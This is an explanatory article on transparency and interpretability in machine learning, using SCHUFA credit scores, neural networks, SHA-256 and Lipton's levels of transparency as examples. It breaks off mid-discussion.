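# Transparency in machine learning: black-box models, transparent models and the levels between them

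## What are a black-box model and a transparent model?

In machine learning, a black-box model is one whose workings a person cannot follow because they are secret or too complex. A transparent model is one that a person can understand from the model itself, without a separate explanation. Researchers broadly accept this distinction but disagree about most of the details, including how much a person must understand before a model counts as transparent.

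In 2026 the German credit bureau SCHUFA introduced a score that banks can consult, alongside other data, when they decide whether to grant someone a loan. The score is the sum of points for twelve criteria and lies between 100 and 999. Anyone who has their own data can calculate their score by hand. One criterion is past payment defaults. A person with no default on file gets 264 points, while a person who has settled one gets 100, rising to 135 a year after the settlement and 152 after two years. A person with an unpaid default gets no overall score. Another criterion is the number of credit enquiries from outside the banking sector in the past twelve months. A person gets 99 points for one enquiry or none, 71 for two, and 0 for four or more.

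A bank could make the same prediction with a neural network. The network's inputs are numbers that describe the applicant. Each unit in the first layer multiplies these numbers by its own weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. The next layer does the same with the results, and the final output is an estimated chance that the applicant will repay. A network with 250 inputs, two layers of 1,000 units and one output has 250,000 + 1,000,000 + 1,000 weights, or about 1.25 million. A person doing one multiplication a second without stopping would need about two weeks to score a single applicant, and this network is small by current standards.

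Both the table and the network are models, which are functions that turn an input (facts about the applicant) into an output (a score or a probability). The numbers inside a model, such as the 264 points for a clean record or the 1.25 million numbers in the network, are its parameters, or weights. Training sets a network's parameters. A program repeatedly compares the network's outputs with known outcomes, here whether past borrowers repaid, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Nobody picks the weights by hand, which is a large part of why nobody can say what most of them are for. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024) gives an imaginary example in which neuron 456, in the middle of a network, holds the value 0.42 and no one can tell what that value means. Someone who did the two weeks of arithmetic would therefore get the right output but understand very little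 about it.

### Two senses of "black box"

The phrase is older than machine learning. During the Second World War, engineers at MIT's Radiation Laboratory housed amplifiers, filters and other radar components in black-speckled cases, and the name spread from there into cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, used "Black Box theory" for the case where an observer cannot directly inspect every part of a system. Ashby's example is a sealed device covered in switches and dials. An experimenter flips the switches, writes down what happens and looks for regularities. With enough records the experimenter may predict the device very well, but still cannot deduce what is inside, because many different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour from outside. (Claude Shannon had shown this for electrical networks.)

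An engineer can sensibly treat a system as a black box even when it would be easy to look inside. In machine learning, the term is usually a criticism, and it has two meanings. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) says that a black box may be a function too complicated for any human to comprehend or a function that is proprietary.

SCHUFA did not publish the formula for its older credit scores, which drew on roughly 250 data points, according to BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score*. An applicant who had failed to get credit for a car sued to see the formula. Germany's Federal Court of Justice sided with SCHUFA and accepted the scoring method as a trade secret, as the trade association BIIA's *German Supreme Court credit scoring methods can be protected as trade secrets* reports. The method may still have been easy to follow. SCHUFA says it uses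 logistic regression and gradient tree boosting for scoring. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability, so a model with few inputs is similar to a points table. Gradient tree boosting adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees, and most readers might not be able to follow a full printout of it. An applicant who cannot see the method cannot tell how much of the difficulty in understanding a score comes from secrecy and how much from complexity.

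An open-weight language model is the opposite case. Anyone can download its parameters, and a programmer can inspect any multiplication between the user's question and the model's reply. But *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) notes that even someone with all the necessary training cannot examine a model with so many weights and connections, and that developers may replace the model with a new version before anyone finishes reviewing it.

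The commercial models behind ChatGPT are black boxes in both senses. OpenAI keeps their weights private, and even if it published them, the public would understand the models about as poorly as it understands open-weight models.

Keeping a model secret can hide even simple facts about it. COMPAS is a proprietary model that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its score does not depend on how serious the current crime is, which the court is supposed to weigh separately. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know that the score leaves out the seriousness of the crime, which they could see if the model were transparent.

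### Opaque to whom, and when

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, looked at systems that classify and rank, such as spam filters, search engines and credit scores, and found three sources of opacity where Rudin has two. The first is secrecy by companies and states, the second is readers' lack of technical skill, and the third is machine learning itself and the scale at which it has to run to be useful. The first and third match Rudin's two senses fairly well. Burrell adds the second because a statistician can understand a logistic regression printed in full, but many credit applicants can't. The sources also call for different remedies. Publication ends secrecy, and teaching or a competent adviser can make up for missing skill, but none of these makes a model with a billion weights understandable.

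The philosopher Paul Humphreys defined opacity relative to a person in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008). The paper is about scientific simulations, but later writers on opacity applied the idea to machine learning. A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning roughly the steps that matter for judging whether the result is justified. It is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X ever to know them all.

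Under this definition, a model is opaque only relative to a particular person at a particular time. SCHUFA says that it disclosed its scoring procedures to the data-protection authority, so the same formula could be opaque to an applicant and much less so to an official. Opacity can also change over time. Humphreys argues that if a mathematician found an exact solution to equations that scientists can now only work through by computer, the opacity between model and result would disappear. Which elements are relevant also depends on the person. For example, one reader of a proof needs to see a step that another finds too trivial to count.

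Taken strictly, the definition makes a process opaque to a person who misses one relevant element out of a thousand, just as it does to a person who misses all of them. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues for treating opacity as a matter of degree, which fits better with how people talk about models.

Wood and Rebera make a related distinction between systems that are opaque in practice, to users who lack the skill or time to understand them, and systems that are opaque in principle, which no human is in a position to understand. They consider virtually all models trained on large datasets opaque in both senses. The claim that these models are opaque in principle seems too strong. Two of their reasons for it are that the relevant mathematics or natural laws may not be known yet and that people cannot fully identify what a system's layers mean. Research could change both,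 so they look more like opacity at a time t than like Humphreys's essential opacity. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects to accounts like those of Humphreys and Burrell, which attribute opacity to the limits of the person, because some opacity in machine learning does not arise from those limits.

### What "transparent" means

The word "transparency" has at least four meanings when applied to models. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) associates it with some understanding of the mechanism by which a model works. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) call a model transparent if a person can understand it by itself, with no added explanation. Some authors call a model transparent to the extent that a person can predict what it will do. In politics and company announcements, transparency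 mostly means disclosing information about the model.

A model can be transparent in one of these ways and not in another. Ashby's experimenter may predict what the sealed device will do without understanding its mechanism. A researcher who spends months probing a neural network with special tools may come to understand part of its mechanism, but not from the network alone. Longo and Kudina (2026), in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, point out that publishing code doesn't guarantee understanding if the public cannot read it. They also note that ride-share drivers have worked out tactics for exploiting Uber's surge pricing without ever seeing the algorithm. SCHUFA's points table does well on all four counts because it is public and short, and anyone can check the addition. The company calls it the world's first completely transparent credit score,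 but that is its own claim.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues complain that authors use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, and propose a distinction. They define interpretability as a passive trait, the degree to which a model makes sense to an observer, and treat it as nearly the same as transparency. Explainability is active and covers whatever a model does to make its workings clear. In practice, that often means a post-hoc explanation, in which something other than the model's own calculation produces an account of an output after training. The points table is interpretable by this definition. A neural network has a post-hoc explanation if it comes with a second program that lists the facts that seem to have counted most against an applicant.

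The proposal has not settled how the terms are used. Lipton uses interpretability as the umbrella term, covering both transparency and post-hoc explanation, and says that the word has no formal technical meaning. Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, surveyed the vocabulary and found authors using one term for several ideas and several terms for one idea. They then chose explainability as their umbrella term. The following table compares their usage with three others.

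| | Interpretability | Explainability or explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | How far a model makes sense to a human observer | Any action or procedure by which a model clarifies its workings |
| Rudin | Usually a limit on the model's form that makes it useful to someone or keeps it true to known facts of the field | A separate model that imitates a black box; Rudin finds the name misleading |
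| Markus and colleagues | A property of an explanation: clear and compact | The wider goal: an account both interpretable and faithful to the model |
| Demichelis | A partial reading that leaves some uncertainty | A complete and unambiguous account, as in mathematics |

Rudin and Demichelis differ most in how they use these terms. Rudin treats an ordinary deep network as a standard example of a model that is not interpretable, and considers explanations of it a poor substitute. For Demichelis, interpretation is the most anyone will ever get from such a network, and explanation is out of reach. They hold much the same view, that no one can fully understand how the network works, but state it in opposite words. Markus and colleagues cite Barredo Arrieta and colleagues in support of treating interpretability as a property of explanations, although the earlier paper introduces it as a characteristic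 of models. A reader therefore learns little from the claim that a model is "interpretable" unless the author says in which sense. The meaning of "transparent" is somewhat more consistent, since Markus and colleagues adopt the definition given by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, a model that is understandable by itself.

### Degree and audience

There are many levels of transparency between the points table and the network. Rudin describes a spectrum that runs from fully transparent models, where a person sees how all the variables work together, to models under a light constraint, such as a rule that the output must rise whenever a certain input rises. For example, a lender could build a loan network that never lowers a score because income went up. An applicant would then know that a higher income can't hurt their score, but little else about the model.

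A model's size can affect its transparency more than its type does. Lipton argues that no family of models is transparent by nature, because a very deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be harder to understand than a compact neural network. Twelve criteria with a few possible values each fit on a page, but four thousand would not, even though each line would be just as readable. Partly for this reason, researchers distinguish levels of transparency by whether a person can work through the entire model, state what each part means, or analyse the training procedure.

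How transparent a model is also depends on its audience. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues begin their definition of explainability with "Given a certain audience", and Markus and colleagues say that all of their terms depend on the user, who may be a developer, the owner of a system or a clinician. The same problem arose in the German debate over credit scores. In 2018 the trade journal Kreditwesen called SCHUFA's scores a black box because no outsider could reconstruct them, but added that the debate ignored whether the average consumer could do anything with the formula. According to the SAFE Finance Blog, the European Court of Justice has since treated a complex formula as too complicated for a consumer to follow. SCHUFA responded by simplifying the score so that people could calculate it, as SCHUFA puts it, "without any statistical expertise".

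Some of them were still confused. The German consumer federation (vzbv) collected complaints made to advice centres between March and May 2026, and its *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) describes people who could not tell why their rating had dropped when nothing in their finances had changed. One had more than 300,000 euros available, no debts and a score of 695. Another asked what his flat had to do with his finances. The federation warns that these individual cases don't show how common such problems are.

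They do suggest how a person can have the whole calculation and still lack the understanding they wanted. The points table lets someone recompute today's score, but it can't explain why the score fell from last month's, because that also requires the old formula, which SCHUFA never published. The table also doesn't explain why length of residence should count towards creditworthiness, which is a question about borrowers in general and about SCHUFA's choice of criteria. A credit analyst might know this from experience, but most applicants don't.

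A lender may also consult a different model. During the changeover, only around 25 percent of the companies that had bought SCHUFA's older industry scores were using the new one, according to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*. An applicant could add up all twelve criteria correctly and still be refused on the basis of an older score, which has no such table.

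## Does transparency mean being able to predict a model?

The ability to predict a model's output is better treated as evidence of transparency than as its definition. Some researchers do define transparency this way, and they like the definition because they can test it. By that definition, SCHUFA's score is transparent to an applicant who has the points table and can work out the score before SCHUFA reports it. But people can predict a model well without understanding it, and they can read every step of a published procedure without being able to predict its output.

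### Where the definition comes from

Authors who define interpretability by prediction usually cite Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*. The paper is about summarising data, specifically how to give someone an idea of what a huge collection of images looks like. One way is to show them a few typical images, called prototypes. Kim and colleagues add "criticisms", images that the prototypes represent badly, because people tend to over-generalise from typical cases.

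To test whether this helped, the researchers defined a method as interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". In a pilot study, three people each answered 21 questions that asked them to assign a new image to one of several groups. They saw either all the images in each group, only prototypes, prototypes with criticisms, or a small random selection. The researchers recorded how often people were right and how many minutes they took per question.

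Later authors changed the wording. *Interpretability*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning, attributes to the same paper the definition "the degree to which a human can consistently predict the model's result". This version is about a model instead of a method, makes interpretability a matter of degree and no longer mentions efficiency. *Model Transparency and Interpretability* (Delcaillau, Ly and colleagues, 2022), a survey for the insurance industry, repeats it. Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* has another variant, in which a well-informed person could consistently predict the model's outputs and behaviours.

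These are all definitions of interpretability. Mittelstadt reserves "transparency" for questions about how people designed, tested and govern a system. But in the earlier *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) use the word for how a model functions internally, as opposed to how it behaves.

To conclude that "transparent means predictable", one must also treat interpretability and transparency as the same thing, as Barredo Arrieta and colleagues nearly do. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) accepts equating the two only for someone who looks at the algorithm alone, and finds this too narrow for the European Union's AI Act, whose concept of transparency is broader. Repeated citation has given the definition more authority than it had in the original pilot study, which had three participants.

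### Two tests

Been Kim also co-wrote the paper that made prediction a general test of interpretability, *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). It defines interpretability as the ability to explain something, or present it in understandable terms, to a human. The most direct way to measure this would be to test whether explanations help experts do their real work, such as doctors making diagnoses, but these experiments are expensive. For cheaper experiments with lay people, the paper suggests two tasks that involve prediction.

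In forward simulation, a person gets an input and an explanation, then predicts the model's output. With the bank's neural network, the person might read an applicant's file and a list of the facts that usually affect the network's output most, then predict whether the network will approve the loan. The prediction is correct if it matches the network's output, even if the network is wrong about the applicant.

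In counterfactual simulation, the person also gets the output and must say what change to the input would make the model give a different output. For example, a participant who is told that the network refused the loan has to find a change that would get it approved, such as paying off a credit card. The explanation in both tasks can be the model itself, so researchers can use these tasks to test a points table as well as a network with a post-hoc explanation.

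Hase and Bansal (2020) changed the second task in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. They edited the input themselves and asked people to predict the new output, because collecting people's own edits is hard at scale. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) use this version with language models. It is easier to score but less demanding. A loan applicant has to come up with the right change, and someone who can correctly predict the effect of a proposed change might never have thought of it.

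According to *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024), good performance on either task can provide evidence that an explanation is both intelligible and faithful to the model. Poor performance is hard to interpret, because participants may have misunderstood a faithful explanation or understood an unfaithful one.

### Turning guesses into a score

*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo et al., 2020) points out that there is no fixed procedure for measuring how well people can reproduce a model's output. One could count the share of outputs a person gets right or measure how far each guess is from the output.

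Virgolin and colleagues scored predictions as right or wrong in an online survey about mathematical formulas. In one question, participants saw the formula (5x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14), with x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 6.28, and chose which of four numbers was closest to the output. The numerator is 41 and the cosine of 3.14 is almost exactly −1, so the answer is −41. The wrong options were −410, 410 and −20.5. Someone who picks −20.5 misses by 20.5 and someone who picks 410 misses by 451, but both count as wrong. Measuring the distance from the correct answer would distinguish these errors, but a small distance doesn't guarantee the right decision. If a lender refuses everyone below a cutoff, a guess that is one point off can still get the decision wrong.

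People who know nothing about the model can score well on both measures. Suppose the bank's network approves 95% of applicants. A person who has never seen the network and always guesses "approve" will be right 95% of the time.

A loan officer who has studied the network might even score lower than someone who always guesses "approve". Suppose the network refuses 50 of 1,000 applicants. The officer correctly predicts 40 of those refusals, but also expects a refusal for 60 of the 950 people whom the network approves. The officer is then right about 930 applicants, or 93%, while always guessing "approve" is right for 95%. The score reflects the officer's knowledge only if refusals and approvals count equally. The officer then gets 80% on the refusals and about 94% on the approvals, for an average of 87%. The person who always guesses "approve" gets 0% and 100%, for an average of 50%.

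People can also score well by knowing the subject. If a network correctly classifies 90% of film reviews as positive or negative, a reader can predict about 90% of its outputs by judging the reviews. Doshi-Velez and Kim's wording makes clear which answer is correct, but participants can still guess the truth and hope that the model agrees.

Hase and Bansal dealt with this by balancing their test items between those the model got right and those it got wrong, so a participant who always predicted the true answer would score only about half. They also measured how well participants predicted the model before seeing any explanations. They tested participants on different items from the ones explained, since many explanations give away the output, and required them to answer every item.

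That last rule matters because an explanation that covers only a few inputs can look excellent if people are free to skip the rest. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* instead scores only the inputs for which the explanation implies an answer. The same explanation could therefore score well by one method and badly by the other.

### The case for the definition

Despite these difficulties, a definition based on prediction has one big advantage, because an experiment can show that someone is unable to predict a model. Molnar also quotes a definition by the computer scientist Tim Miller, the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Leblanc, 2023) requires an understanding of the role of each parameter and feature and of how they interact. These definitions are probably closer to what most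 people mean by understanding a model, but it is much less clear how to test whether someone has that understanding.

Asking people whether they understand a model is a poor substitute for testing whether they can predict its behaviour. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) cites a warning that human judges favour simpler descriptions, so researchers who rely on their opinions may build persuasive systems instead of transparent ones. If someone finds an explanation convincing but predicts no better afterwards, they have probably learned little about the model from it.

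People can also use prediction to compare very different kinds of model. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes. Counting the parts doesn't answer this, because features and prototypes are different things. If people can predict one model more accurately than the other after the same amount of study, that is at least a reason to call the first model easier to understand.

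Users often need to predict what a model will do. A radiologist who can tell which scans a model will misread knows which ones to check. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) argues that most measures of explanation methods are theoretical and take little account of the people who will use the methods. The paper reports tests with 1,150 participants.

Perfect prediction may be unnecessary even in dangerous settings. For safety-critical applications, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, requires that the system's general behaviour be explainable and traceable, but not that experts be able to predict every output.

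The argument for the definition depends on an inference, stated by Hase and Bansal, that a person's ability to predict a model's behaviour indicates that they understand why it produces its outputs. This seems right for the points table but fails for many other models.

### Predicting a black box

Hase and Bansal's own experiment shows that people can often predict a model's outputs without knowing how it works. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students saw 16 inputs together with the outputs of a neural network. One network classified film reviews, and another used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Before they got any explanation, the students correctly predicted 69.7% of the outputs on new inputs. They had no access to the networks' weights and probably couldn't have interpreted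 them. Someone who had watched the same network for a year would presumably make better predictions, but might know just as little about how it worked.

In *Teaching Responsible Data Science*, Stoyanovich and Lewis (2019) describe interpretability partly as the extent to which someone can predict what will happen. They note that a person can have a feel for how a system operates without understanding why it produced a given result. They use "explainability" for communicating the system's internal mechanics.

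Predictions based on a model's past outputs tend to go wrong on unfamiliar inputs. Mittelstadt and colleagues similarly compare simple approximations of complex models to Newtonian physics, which is good enough for most engineering but breaks down at very large and very small scales.

They also borrow an example from Miller. Someone believes that a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee. If told that it has three wings, they assume it lost one and still say "bee", but if told that it has two, they may well say "fly". An observer who had only tried removing one wing would conclude that the number of wings makes no difference, and would get the next case wrong. The observer's rule fit every case so far, but those cases didn't show where it would fail.

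Forecasts of AI performance show even more clearly that people can predict a model without understanding it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company forecast the model's final loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. OpenAI fitted a curve to the results of smaller models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The forecast, made shortly after GPT-4's training began, was accurate. A similar curve, fitted to models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power, predicted how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems. GPT-4's final weights did not exist yet, so nobody could have understood them.

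Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected benchmark scores for about 100 publicly available language models, without training any themselves. They could predict from results on simple tests how well models such as GPT-4 would perform as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps.

These are forecasts of averages. Someone who knows that a model will solve two thirds of a set of problems may have no idea which ones. The trends can also change. OpenAI's GPT-4 Technical Report mentions a task called Hindsight Neglect, on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the pattern, and nobody could have predicted that reversal from the curve alone.

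### A public procedure that nobody can predict

A cryptographic hash function turns a message of any length into a number of fixed length. SHA-256, a US government standard, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The procedure is public. It cuts the message into blocks and puts each block through 64 rounds of shifting, comparing and adding bits. Each operation is simple enough to do by hand. In 2014 the programmer Ken Shirriff did one round with pencil and paper in 16 minutes and 45 seconds. At that rate, the 64 rounds for a short message would take about 18 hours.

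The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Knowing the first doesn't help you guess the second. Bitcoin depends on this unpredictability. To add transactions to its public record, a computer has to find an input whose hash falls below a certain target, and the best published method is to try enormous numbers of inputs. A shortcut would save its finder a lot of money on electricity, but nobody has found one or proved that none exists.

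SHA-256 is not a machine-learning model, since its designers wrote it by hand, but a lender could use it to make decisions. Suppose the lender approves an application if the hash of the applicant's full name is an even number. Every applicant could fully understand this rule and why it is a bad way to decide who gets a loan. Yet no one could correctly predict the decision for a new name more than about half the time without doing the calculation. A lender that drew lots in public would be even harder to predict, because there would be no calculation to do.

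Ordinary formulas have the same problem to a smaller degree. From 334 survey responses, Virgolin and colleagues fitted an equation that estimates how well people will cope with a formula, as a percentage that combines correct answers with confidence. Adding a number to a formula lowers the estimate by 0.9 points. Taking the sine of something lowers it by 4.1 points, or by 8.6 if the sine applies directly to another non-arithmetic function, such as a square root. The equation accounts for only about half of the variation in the answers, but respondents could see every formula in full, and some formulas were still much harder than others. *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* (2023) states in its subtitle that transparency is necessary but not sufficient for comprehension.

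### Running the steps or taking a shortcut

A defender of the definition could reply that anyone can predict a hash by carrying out the published procedure. That is true if "predict" means running the same steps as the model to get its output. But "predict" can also mean reaching the output by a shortcut, with less work than the model does, as when someone says "she has an unpaid default, so she won't get an overall score."

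If running a model's steps on a computer counts as predicting it, then every model with published weights is predictable, as long as the person can also reproduce any random choices it makes. Anyone could "predict" an open-weight language model's reply by downloading the model and asking it the question. The definition would make these models transparent, although they are among the clearest examples of black boxes. Requiring people to do the work by hand rules them out, but not for a very good reason, since the person who spent two weeks on the bank's network would pass the test and still not know what any of the middle numbers meant.

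If only shortcuts count, the hash function is completely opaque, even though its steps are public and simple. The following table compares the two abilities with understanding the steps.

| | Running the steps | Taking a shortcut | Following what each step does |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA's points table | By hand, in minutes | Often possible | Yes |
| The bank's network, after a year of watching its outputs | Only with the weights, and in practice a computer | Often possible for familiar kinds of applicant | The arithmetic, but not what the values mean |
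| SHA-256 | By hand, in about 18 hours | No known method | Yes |
| An open-weight language model | Only by computer | Sometimes possible | The arithmetic, but mostly not what the values mean |

The word "efficiently" in Kim and colleagues' original definition excludes most cases where a person predicts a model's output by running its steps, but later versions omit it. Restoring the word would make the definition more precise, because it would then measure whether a person has a description of the model that is both accurate and short enough to use.

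The difference hardly matters for small models. Adding up twelve numbers takes a minute or so, and someone who knows SCHUFA's table can tell without adding anything that a second credit enquiry lowers the score by 28 points. This may be why equating transparency with prediction seems natural to people who are thinking of a points table or a short decision tree.

### What prediction leaves out

Suppose a lender replaced its points table with a neural network that gave the same output for every possible applicant. Someone who predicts from past decisions would do equally well with either model, so a test based on such predictions could not distinguish them. But only the table would let a reader see which criteria the lender uses and how much each one counts. Any definition of transparency based only on how well people predict outputs from inputs leaves out this difference, because the two models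 differ only in how they compute the output.

Counterfactual questions, which ask how a model's output would change if an input changed, can test understanding better than prediction alone. A judge who has seen hundreds of COMPAS scores might guess the next one fairly well from the defendant's age and record, without realising that the score ignores how serious the current crime is. Asking the judge to predict scores for typical defendants may not expose the mistake, since serious crimes and long records could often go together. Asking whether the score would change if only the crime were different would expose it. More varied changes make it harder to answer well from habit alone, so good answers are better evidence that a person knows which inputs the model uses.

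Even a perfect result on such a test would not show whether the model's reasons were good. Mittelstadt and colleagues want explanations to let people debate whether a decision was justified and contest it if it was not. A loan applicant may correctly predict a refusal, but to challenge it they need to know which facts about them the model used, whether those facts were accurate, and whether a lender should consider them at all.

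## What are the levels of model transparency?

Lipton distinguishes three levels at which a person can understand a model. Simulatability concerns the whole model, decomposability concerns its parts, and algorithmic transparency concerns the procedure that trained it. Later authors mostly kept these names, but they disagree about what algorithmic transparency means and whether a model that has simulatability must also have the other two. (IEEE 7001, an engineering standard, also has "levels" of transparency, but they grade how much information different groups of people receive.)

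### Simulatability: the whole model

A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. A person can easily do this with SCHUFA's points table, which only requires looking up and adding twelve values, but not with the bank's network, which would take two weeks per applicant.

What counts as a reasonable time is subjective, but Lipton argues that the limited speed of human thought keeps the ambiguity within several orders of magnitude. One person might give up after a minute and another after a working week, but neither could work through a language model with 100 billion weights. If the model uses every weight for each piece of a word, a person doing one multiplication a second would need more than 3,000 years per piece.

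Lipton also notes that simulatability could depend on the total size of the model or on the length of one calculation. These can be very different in a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions, with each answer determining the next question. A full tree of depth 10 holds 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 512 = 1,023 questions, but each prediction uses only 10 of them. At five seconds a question, a loan officer could score an applicant in under a minute but would need about 85 minutes to read the whole tree. Each extra level adds one question to the calculation and roughly doubles the size of the tree, so a tree of depth 20 has over a million questions. In a linear model, size and calculation length grow together because every calculation uses every weight.

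Researchers use both versions. *Interpretable DNA Sequence Classification via Dynamic Feature Generation in Decision Trees* (2026) requires that a biologist be able to work out the prediction for a single example step by step. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) require that a person be able to inspect the entire model at once. They limited their ordinary decision trees to a depth of six, which allows at most 63 questions. A tree of depth 10 would meet the first requirement but exceed this limit.

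The right version depends on what the person wants to know. An applicant who wants to check a refusal needs only the ten questions that led to it. A regulator looking for an unfair rule needs the whole tree, because the rule could be on a branch that none of the sampled applicants reached.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel objects to the weaker version in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*. Creel argues that following one path from input to output isn't enough to call a whole model transparent, since a very complex model may have a few easy paths. Suppose the bank adds a rule that rejects anyone with an unpaid default before the application reaches the network. An applicant with an unpaid default could then follow the entire calculation in one step, but the bank's other decisions would be as opaque as before. Creel doesn't think trying every path solves this either, because a person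 can't know they have covered all the paths without already knowing how the model's parts fit together.

### Decomposability: the parts

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that a person can state. Lipton's example is a question in a decision tree that picks out all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. A doctor can understand this question without seeing the rest of the tree. The loan officer's tree of depth 10 can therefore be decomposable even if nobody could take in all 1,023 questions. In the DNA paper, the questions correspond to specific sequence patterns, so biologists can compare them with known biology and plan gene-editing experiments to test them.

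The bank's network isn't decomposable because no one can say what most of its middle values mean. A much simpler model can also fail to be decomposable if its inputs have no meaningful names. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Credit Approval* dataset holds 690 real credit card applications, with 15 inputs each. To protect confidentiality, its creators replaced all the input names and values with meaningless symbols. *Sparsity in Optimal Randomized Classification Trees* (2020) reports that a tree using one of these inputs was right about 86.7% of the time on applications it had not been trained on. An outsider could use such a model by hand in seconds, but couldn't tell whether the input was income or postcode. The card issuer presumably could, so the same model may be decomposable to one person and not to another.

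A parameter may not mean what its name suggests. Lipton warns that the weights of a linear model can change with the choice of inputs, and mentions that the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model includes indicators such as old age. Suppose 800 of 1,000 older people get vaccinated, but only 200 of 1,000 younger people do. Among the older people, 15% of the vaccinated and 20% of the unvaccinated catch flu. Among the younger people, the figures are 3% and 4%. Vaccinated people catch flu less often in each age group, but more often overall (12.6% against 7.2%), because most of them are older.

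The vaccine helps both age groups, but 126 of the 1,000 vaccinated people catch flu, compared with 72 of the 1,000 unvaccinated, because most of the vaccinated are old. A linear model that doesn't include age will add 5.4 percentage points of risk for being vaccinated, while one that includes age will subtract 3. Both weights are labelled "vaccination" and both describe the data correctly, but someone who read the first as the effect of the vaccine would draw a dangerous conclusion.

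### Algorithmic transparency: the training procedure

In Lipton's sense, a model has algorithmic transparency if people can analyse its training mathematically, for example to work out whether training will converge and whether there is only one solution.

Linear regression does well here. For a model with two weights, the error on past borrowers forms a landscape in which each point on the ground is a pair of weights and the height is the error. With the usual squared error, the landscape is a bowl with a single lowest point, which a standard calculation finds. This also holds for new data, so a bank could retrain the model every month without training getting stuck. But if one input duplicates another, such as income in euros and income in cents, the bowl becomes a valley with infinitely many lowest points, all of which give the same predictions on that data.

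Deep networks lack these guarantees. Training usually starts from random weights, and different starting points can lead to different networks. Lipton says researchers cannot guarantee in advance that training will work on a new problem. He also says humans have none of the three forms of transparency. For example, the bank can't inspect the parts of a loan officer's brain or prove that the officer's training had a unique result.

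Decision trees are a less clear case, though they are a textbook example of a transparent model. As *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI* (2024) explains, finding an optimal tree is NP-complete, which means roughly that no known method can do it quickly in every case. The common method CART is therefore greedy. It starts at the top of the tree with the question that best separates the cases, then does the same within each resulting group, regardless of how each choice affects later splits.

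For example, suppose a lender has 400 past borrowers, whose loans and salaries are each in euros or francs, with 100 people in each of the four combinations. Everyone whose loan and salary are in the same currency repaid, and everyone else defaulted. A tree that splits on both currencies would classify every borrower correctly. But splitting on only one of them leaves two groups in which exactly half defaulted, so a greedy method gains nothing from either split. It may start with the borrower's month of birth if that happens to separate those who repaid from those who defaulted slightly.

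CART always finishes and, apart from ties, gives the same tree for the same data, but it doesn't guarantee that the tree is close to the best one. In *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019) wrote that such methods sometimes produce "unquestionably suboptimal models", and introduced the first practical algorithm that finds optimal trees for yes-or-no inputs. Billa and colleagues tested a successor of this algorithm and found that it produced smaller trees than the ordinary method but took up to a hundred times as long to train.

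### Do the levels contain one another?

Lipton presents simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency as separate notions. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues turned them into nested levels, with simulatability at the top. In their scheme, every simulatable model is also decomposable, and every decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent. A decision tree is simulatable if it is small enough for a person to work through as a whole. A larger tree is only decomposable, and an even larger one with complicated inputs is only algorithmically transparent.

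*Greybox XAI* (2022) repeats this ranking as three degrees of transparency. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (Belle and Papantonis, 2020) numbers the levels in the opposite order, so its "first level" is simulatability. "Level three" could therefore refer to either end of the ranking.

Two small models cast doubt on the idea that the levels are nested. One is the credit card model with a single anonymous input. Anyone can work through it by hand, so it meets Lipton's test of simulatability, but it isn't decomposable for outsiders, because they don't know what the input means.

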